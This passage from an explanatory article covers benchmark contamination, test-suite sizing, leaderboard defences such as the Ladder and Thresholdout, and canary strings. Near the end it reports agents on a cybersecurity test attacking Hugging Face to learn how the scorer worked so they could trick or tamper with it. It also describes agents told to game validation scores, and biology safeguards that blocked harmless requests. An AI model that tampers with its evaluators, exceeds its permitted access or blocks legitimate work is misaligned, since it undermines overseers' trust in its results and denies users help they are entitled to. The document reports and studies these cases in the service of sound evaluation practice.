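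If contamination inflates a dangerous-capability score, the developer may apply safeguards that the model doesn't need. Whether this is a serious problem depends partly on the costs. Let $H$ be the cost of leaving a dangerous model unprotected and $C$ the cost of protecting a harmless one. Safeguards are worthwhile if the probability of danger exceeds

$$\frac{C}{C+H}.$$

If $H$ is a thousand times $C$, a probability of 0.1% is enough. By this reasoning, a false alarm matters little, and the more serious error is a low score caused by unlearning, refusals or poor prompting.

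But the harm to users is not negligible. In August 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company had cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% because too many of them stopped harmless requests. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* acknowledges that the public model still wasn't usable for professional biology research or drug development, since it passed requests on virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model. No contaminated score caused these blocks, but they show how an unnecessary safeguard can hinder users. Anthropic's change also shows that a developer can loosen safeguards later, which limits the damage from a false alarm.

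The stronger objection is that developers learn to discount the alarm after repeated false alarms. For example, in Anthropic's test of covert influence campaigns, a version of Mythos 5.1 without refusal training scored in the range associated with the higher risk tier. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test seemed saturated and used simulated targets instead of people. This may well be the right reading of a poor test, but it also means that the test can't trigger the higher tier, however dangerous the next model is.

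In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 did not reach CB-2 and thinks most of its biology decisions turn out well, but objects that nobody outside the company knows what score would have changed this one. In the exercise for Mythos 5.2, graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, yet no report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Without a threshold stated in advance, a developer can cite whichever figure supports its decision.

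The case for tolerating false alarms is therefore strongest when a high score triggers a definite, reversible precaution, and weak when the developer responds to a doubtful high score by reinterpreting the threshold. In the latter case, a contaminated suite also does lasting damage, because once a model scores 100%, the suite can't measure any increase in danger in later models.

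## Running a suite so that its scores keep their meaning

Maintainers can prevent much of this damage, or at least measure it. Most of the remedies cost money or make scores less precise, and some work only if maintainers adopt them before anyone evaluates a model on the suite.

### Before anyone uses the suite

The size of a suite should follow from the smallest difference that would change a decision. Suppose that exactly one of two models is right on a share $q$ of the items. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of $\delta$ between them at the 95% level, the maintainer needs about

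$$n\approx\frac{7.8\,q}{\delta^2}$$

items. ImageNet models disagree in this way on about 15% of pictures. At that rate, a difference of 2 points takes about 2,900 items and a difference of 1 point takes 11,700.

If a model gets through $n$ prompts without failing, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about $3/n$. To show with 95% confidence that a model fails less than once in 1,000 requests, a developer needs about 3,000 prompts without a single failure.

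Labels also cost money. If annotators are unreliable, collecting only one label per item is the best choice for benchmarking, according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*. This works for a suite that ranks models, but wrong labels still distort the scores. If a random share $e$ of labels in a two-class test is wrong, a model with accuracy $a$ scores $e+(1-2e)a$. With 5% wrong labels, accuracies of 80% and 90% become scores of 77% and 86%. The order is still right, but both scores are too low, so a suite with a fixed threshold needs more careful labelling.

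For each item, the maintainer should record its source, author and date, what the label originally meant, and which person or device produced the data. This takes minutes while the suite is being built, but auditors of the UCR archive could not recover the information for many datasets years later. A program can find exact duplicates after stripping punctuation from texts or rescaling each time series to the same mean and spread. Looser matching finds near-duplicates, which people have to check. The maintainer should search for duplicates before splitting the data, so that related items stay in the same split.

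Finally, the maintainer seals a random part of the suite and scores no model on it. This removes the distribution gap from later comparisons, but perhaps half of the items go unused for years. A sealed part is stricter than the usual private test set, because developers see scores from a private set and can adapt to it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a common arrangement with a public set for quick experiments, a private set that commercial vendors can't freely access, and regular updates.

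### Limiting and logging queries

Keeping a log of every scored model, with the date, settings and reported score, takes almost no effort. The log provides the number of queries, which is needed to apply the theoretical bounds.

Limits on submissions only partly protect a benchmark. Blum and Hardt reported in 2015 that Kaggle mainly restricted how often entrants could submit, and also rounded scores to five decimal places. This rounding does not affect the majority-vote attack, which works as long as scores are accurate to within about $1/\sqrt n$, or 1 percentage point on 10,000 items. An attacker with 200 submissions could still gain about 4.5 percentage points on a two-class test of that size.

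### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's alternative, the Ladder, reports a new score only when it clearly beats the best one so far. The maintainer chooses a step size $\eta$ and handles each submission as follows:

1. Compute the model's test score.
2. If it exceeds the last reported score by more than $\eta$, round it to the nearest multiple of $\eta$ and report it.
3. Otherwise, report the previous best again.

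Here is a run with a step of 1 point.

| Submission | Actual test score | Reported score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.3% | 80% |
| 2 | 80.8% | 80% |
| 3 | 81.4% | 81% |
| 4 | 81.9% | 81% |
| 5 | 82.7% | 83% |
| 6 | 83.6% | 83% |

The developer of submission 6, like an attacker, learns only that it did not beat 83% by more than a point, even though it may be a real improvement. With a step of 1 point, the reported score can rise at most about 100 times, however many models people submit, so the full history of reported scores fits into a short description.

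A second version needs no fixed step. It reports a new model's score if the model improves on the previous best by more than one standard error of the difference between the two. Suppose that on 10,000 items the new model gets 300 right that the previous best got wrong, and gets 220 wrong that the previous best got right. The gain is 0.8 points and the standard error is $\sqrt{520}$ items, or 0.23 points, so the maintainer reports the new score. Blum and Hardt applied this version to 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle contest on photo quality. The only change in the final top ten was a swap between sixth and eighth place.

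Developers may lose very little if they don't see exact scores. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) tested this in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, using AI agents that wrote and trained their own models. Some agents saw exact validation scores, and others learned only whether each model beat the previous best. On all eight datasets, the agents without exact scores did as well or slightly better on held-out data, though the experiment had only three runs per condition. With 5,000 validation items, 50 queries and at most seven improvements, a general bound puts the first model's score within 2.4 points of its true value and the seventh's within 4.7. The bound fails if a model has memorised the validation data.

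Bertran and colleagues also found a way to check suspicious results. They gave agents direct access to the validation examples and told them to maximise the score by any means. In 38 of 102 cases, the resulting model did more than 10% better on those examples than on held-out data. A fresh agent then tried to rebuild each model from the training data and a description of at most 128 tokens, or pieces of words. The rebuilt model fell clearly short of the original in all 38 cases and in only 6 of the other 64. A maintainer could check a surprising leaderboard entry the same way, with one more training run.

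The Ladder has known weaknesses:

- **Several accounts.** *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of test items sufficient for a given error grows in proportion to the number of accounts an entrant holds. It also grows with the inverse cube of the error, so halving the error takes eight times as many items.
- **Leaks through the best score.** *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes an attack on regression contests, where models predict a quantity, that exploits the reported best score. Its own variant, LadderBoot, compared favourably with the Ladder in experiments. Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, adds randomness and improves the error from the order of $n^{-1/3}$ to $n^{-0.4}$.
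- **Separate scores for each task.** When a suite reports many scores, many more models can be the best at something. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, attacked four collections of language model tests by combining two models at random in thousands of ways. They counted how often the result ranked first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones. This happened in 48.5% of trials on average when the attacker saw only new record totals, and in 95.2% when the attacker saw task scores for every entry that no earlier one had matched or beaten on all tasks.

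Allouah and Duchi used up to 32,768 submissions per attack and leave open how often ordinary development runs into the problem. Still, alignment suites often report a score for each hazard, so their maintainers have reason to release these scores rarely. Requiring a larger improvement before each release also reduces false winners, but if the required improvement is too large, it hides real progress.

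### Thresholdout

Thresholdout, a method by Dwork and colleagues, answers every query but usually reveals nothing new about the hidden items. The maintainer compares the developer's score on the training data, or on a public practice set, with the score on the hidden set, called the holdout. If the two differ by less than a threshold with random noise added, the maintainer returns the score the developer already has. Otherwise, the maintainer returns the holdout score plus noise and deducts one from a fixed budget of corrections.

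In this run, the basic threshold is 4 points and the budget is two corrections.

| Query | Developer's score | Holdout score | Difference | Noisy threshold | Answer | Budget left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.0% | 80.2% | 0.8 | 4.6 | 81.0% | 2 |
| 2 | 84.0% | 81.5% | 2.5 | 3.1 | 84.0% | 2 |
| 3 | 90.0% | 83.0% | 7.0 | 4.9 | 83.8% | 1 |
| 4 | 86.0% | 82.2% | 3.8 | 3.5 | 81.6% | 0 |

After the fourth query, the maintainer stops answering and needs a new holdout. The noise makes the procedure differentially private.

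Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on pure noise, with 10,000 training examples, 10,000 holdout examples and 10,000 attributes. An analyst kept the 500 attributes that seemed most useful and whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets, then combined them into a classifier. The classifier scored over 63% on an ordinary holdout, although its true accuracy was 50%. With Thresholdout and a threshold of 4 points, it hardly overfitted the holdout, and the reported accuracy was off by at most about 4 points.

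### Why few leaderboards use either method

Both methods require that only the maintainer can score models. Most suites are public, so developers can download them and compute exact scores themselves. Researchers also want a score for every model they publish, and the Ladder gives them none unless the model sets a record.

The formal guarantees are weak at realistic sizes. For 1,000 submissions and 10,000 items, Blum and Hardt's proof guarantees scores only to within about 16 points, even with the best step size. Thresholdout's proof requires about 17 million holdout items to guarantee answers to 1,000 queries to within 10 points, with a budget of ten corrections. Both methods do far better in experiments than their proofs guarantee. But the study of Kaggle competitions found little overfitting without them, so many maintainers have no pressing reason to adopt them.

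### Refreshing the items

Neither method helps once items have leaked, so a suite eventually needs new items that match the old ones in kind and difficulty. To get them, writers follow the original instructions, and reviewers rate old and new items together without knowing which are which. Noise in such ratings made the rebuilt ImageNet test harder than intended, so the ratings used to choose items are not enough to show that the sets match.

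Keeping only new items that the best current model gets wrong puts that model at a disadvantage against others. The Max Planck Institute reports a proof that progress can stall after a few rounds when people keep adding items designed to defeat the current models. Dated questions, such as those from yearly competitions, take little work to collect, but the maintainer can't control their difficulty.

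This example follows one refresh from start to finish, using invented numbers. Two years ago, the maintainer of a suite randomly split its 4,000 items into 2,000 public and 2,000 sealed items. Model A finished training before the suite appeared, and model B is new.

1. **Write new items.** The maintainer wants 4,000. If reviewers reject as many drafts as they did for GSM1k, the new set of school maths problems, this takes about 7,000 drafts. At $20 a draft, the bill is $140,000.
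2. **Seal half of them.** A random 2,000 go into use, and the other 2,000 wait for the next refresh.
3. **Score both models on three sets.** The settings are the same throughout.

| | Public items | Sealed items | New items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60.0% | 59.5% | 56.0% |
| Model B | 78.0% | 73.5% | 71.0% |
| B's gain | 18.0 points | 14.0 points | 15.0 points |
| Items only B got right | 480 | 440 | 450 |
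| Items only A got right | 120 | 160 | 150 |

4. **Calculate the inflation.** On the sealed items it is $18.0-14.0=4.0$ points. If $g$ is the gain on a set of $n$ items and $q$ the share on which exactly one model is right, the gain has variance $(q-g^2)/n$. Here $q$ is 0.30 on every set. Adding the variances for the public and sealed sets gives

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.30-0.18^2}{2000}+\frac{0.30-0.14^2}{2000}}=0.0166,$$

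or 1.7 points, so the 95% interval is 0.8 to 7.2 points. Since the two sets differ in difficulty only by chance, the public items probably do overstate B's progress. The new items alone give 3.0 points with an interval of −0.2 to 6.2, which would have left the matter open. Halving the width of these intervals would take four times as many items in each set.

5. **Retire the public items.** The maintainer stops using them for official scores but leaves them online for practice and inspection.
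6. **Link the two versions.** The formerly sealed items join version 2 as common items, meaning items that belong to both versions. Both models did slightly worse on the new items than on the common ones, so the new items seem harder. After applying $\Phi^{-1}$, as in the earlier model of skill and difficulty, A's result falls by 0.09 and B's by 0.07, an average of 0.08. Suppose that a later model scores 80% on the new items. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.80)=0.84$, its equivalent score on unexposed version 1 items is $\Phi(0.84+0.08)$, or about 82%. Sampling error in the link adds about 2 points of uncertainty either way.

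Common items keep scores comparable only while the items remain secret. If B had memorised some of them, the new items would look harder than they are, and the conversion would make later scores too high. The maintainer should therefore watch for common items on which models improve unusually fast, and replace the whole group of common items at the next refresh. More reference models would make the link more precise, but each would have to be run on both sets.

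### Generated items and canary strings

A program can produce new items almost for free, for example by changing the numbers in a maths problem. The answers are reliable if the program computes them, but the items are less varied than their number suggests. If there are $N$ items in groups of $m$ variants, and results within a group have correlation $\rho$, the suite is only as informative as

$$\frac{N}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

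independent items. With 100 templates, 20 variants of each and a correlation of 0.5, 2,000 items are worth about 190. A model can also learn the templates, in which case fresh variants will not reveal the inflation.

Language models can write more varied items, but some will have wrong answers or several defensible ones, and others will repeat well-known questions. The items may also favor the model that wrote them. People therefore have to check at least a random sample. If they find 5 faulty items among 100, the true share of faulty items in the batch could be from about 2% to 11%. A small sample is therefore enough to reject a bad batch, but certifying a good one takes a larger sample.

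A canary string is a long random code that maintainers put into every file of a suite. Developers can search their training data for the string and delete any document that contains it. Outsiders can give a model the first half and check whether it produces the rest, which it is very unlikely to do by guessing. The method takes little effort, but it depends on developers running the filter, and it misses copies that lack the string. Completing the string shows that a model was trained on some document containing it, though perhaps only an article about the suite. A model may also have been trained on the questions and still fail to complete the string.

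*M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, lists further defences, such as encrypting test data and asking companies to guarantee they won't train on it. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) argues for releasing items in a form that models can be evaluated on but cannot learn from.

### Secret items and outside scrutiny

*Charting the European LLM Benchmarking Landscape* (2025) lists two intermediate arrangements between a public suite and a closed one: publishing the questions without labels, and sharing a private set with researchers. Hiding labels works when the answers are hard to produce, but it doesn't help with a refusal suite because everyone knows the answers.

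Secrecy makes faults harder to find. Outsiders discovered the duplicated series in the UCR archive and the missing labels in anomaly detection because they could download the data. M-GATE keeps its test set private and releases only examples that it doesn't use for scoring. These examples illustrate the task but can't show how many live items are faulty. If a maintainer published and retired a random 200 of 2,000 live items each year, outsiders could estimate the error rate. If they found 10 faulty items, the estimated rate would be 5%, with a range of roughly 2% to 9%. The suite would need 200 new items a year to stay the same size.

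When test items are secret, it also matters who can see them. A developer that pays for a suite has an interest in its results, and one that has seen the items has an advantage over its rivals even if it never trains on them, because its staff know what to work on. The maintainer should disclose any such funding or access and keep some items hidden from the sponsor. With 400 hidden items, a score of 80% has a margin of error of about 4 points, so they can reveal a large advantage but not a small one. Handing the whole test to an independent organisation is a cleaner solution, but it costs more and requires everyone to trust that organisation.

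The systems under test are another source of leaks. A company can record prompts sent to its servers, and an agent with tools may look for information about the test. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking the cybersecurity test ExploitGym attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated with Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents' most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could trick it or tamper with it. To keep a test secret, the maintainer therefore has to protect the scoring program and the answers from the agent as well as from its developer. After such an incident, the maintainer should treat the affected items as exposed.

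### Reading a score from an old suite

1. Compare the date of the items with the end of the model's training, and check that all the scores come from the same version of the suite.
2. Work out the margin of error from the number of items, counting variants of one template as a group.
3. Find out how many models, checkpoints or setups the developer scored before reporting this one.
4. Look for results on sealed or newly written items, for an older model as well as the new one.
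5. Check who paid for the suite and who has seen its items, answers or scoring program.
6. Look for an audit of faulty items, and distrust any score higher than the sound items allow.
7. Decide whether the purpose is to rank models or to compare one model with a threshold, because a ranking can be right when every score is too high.
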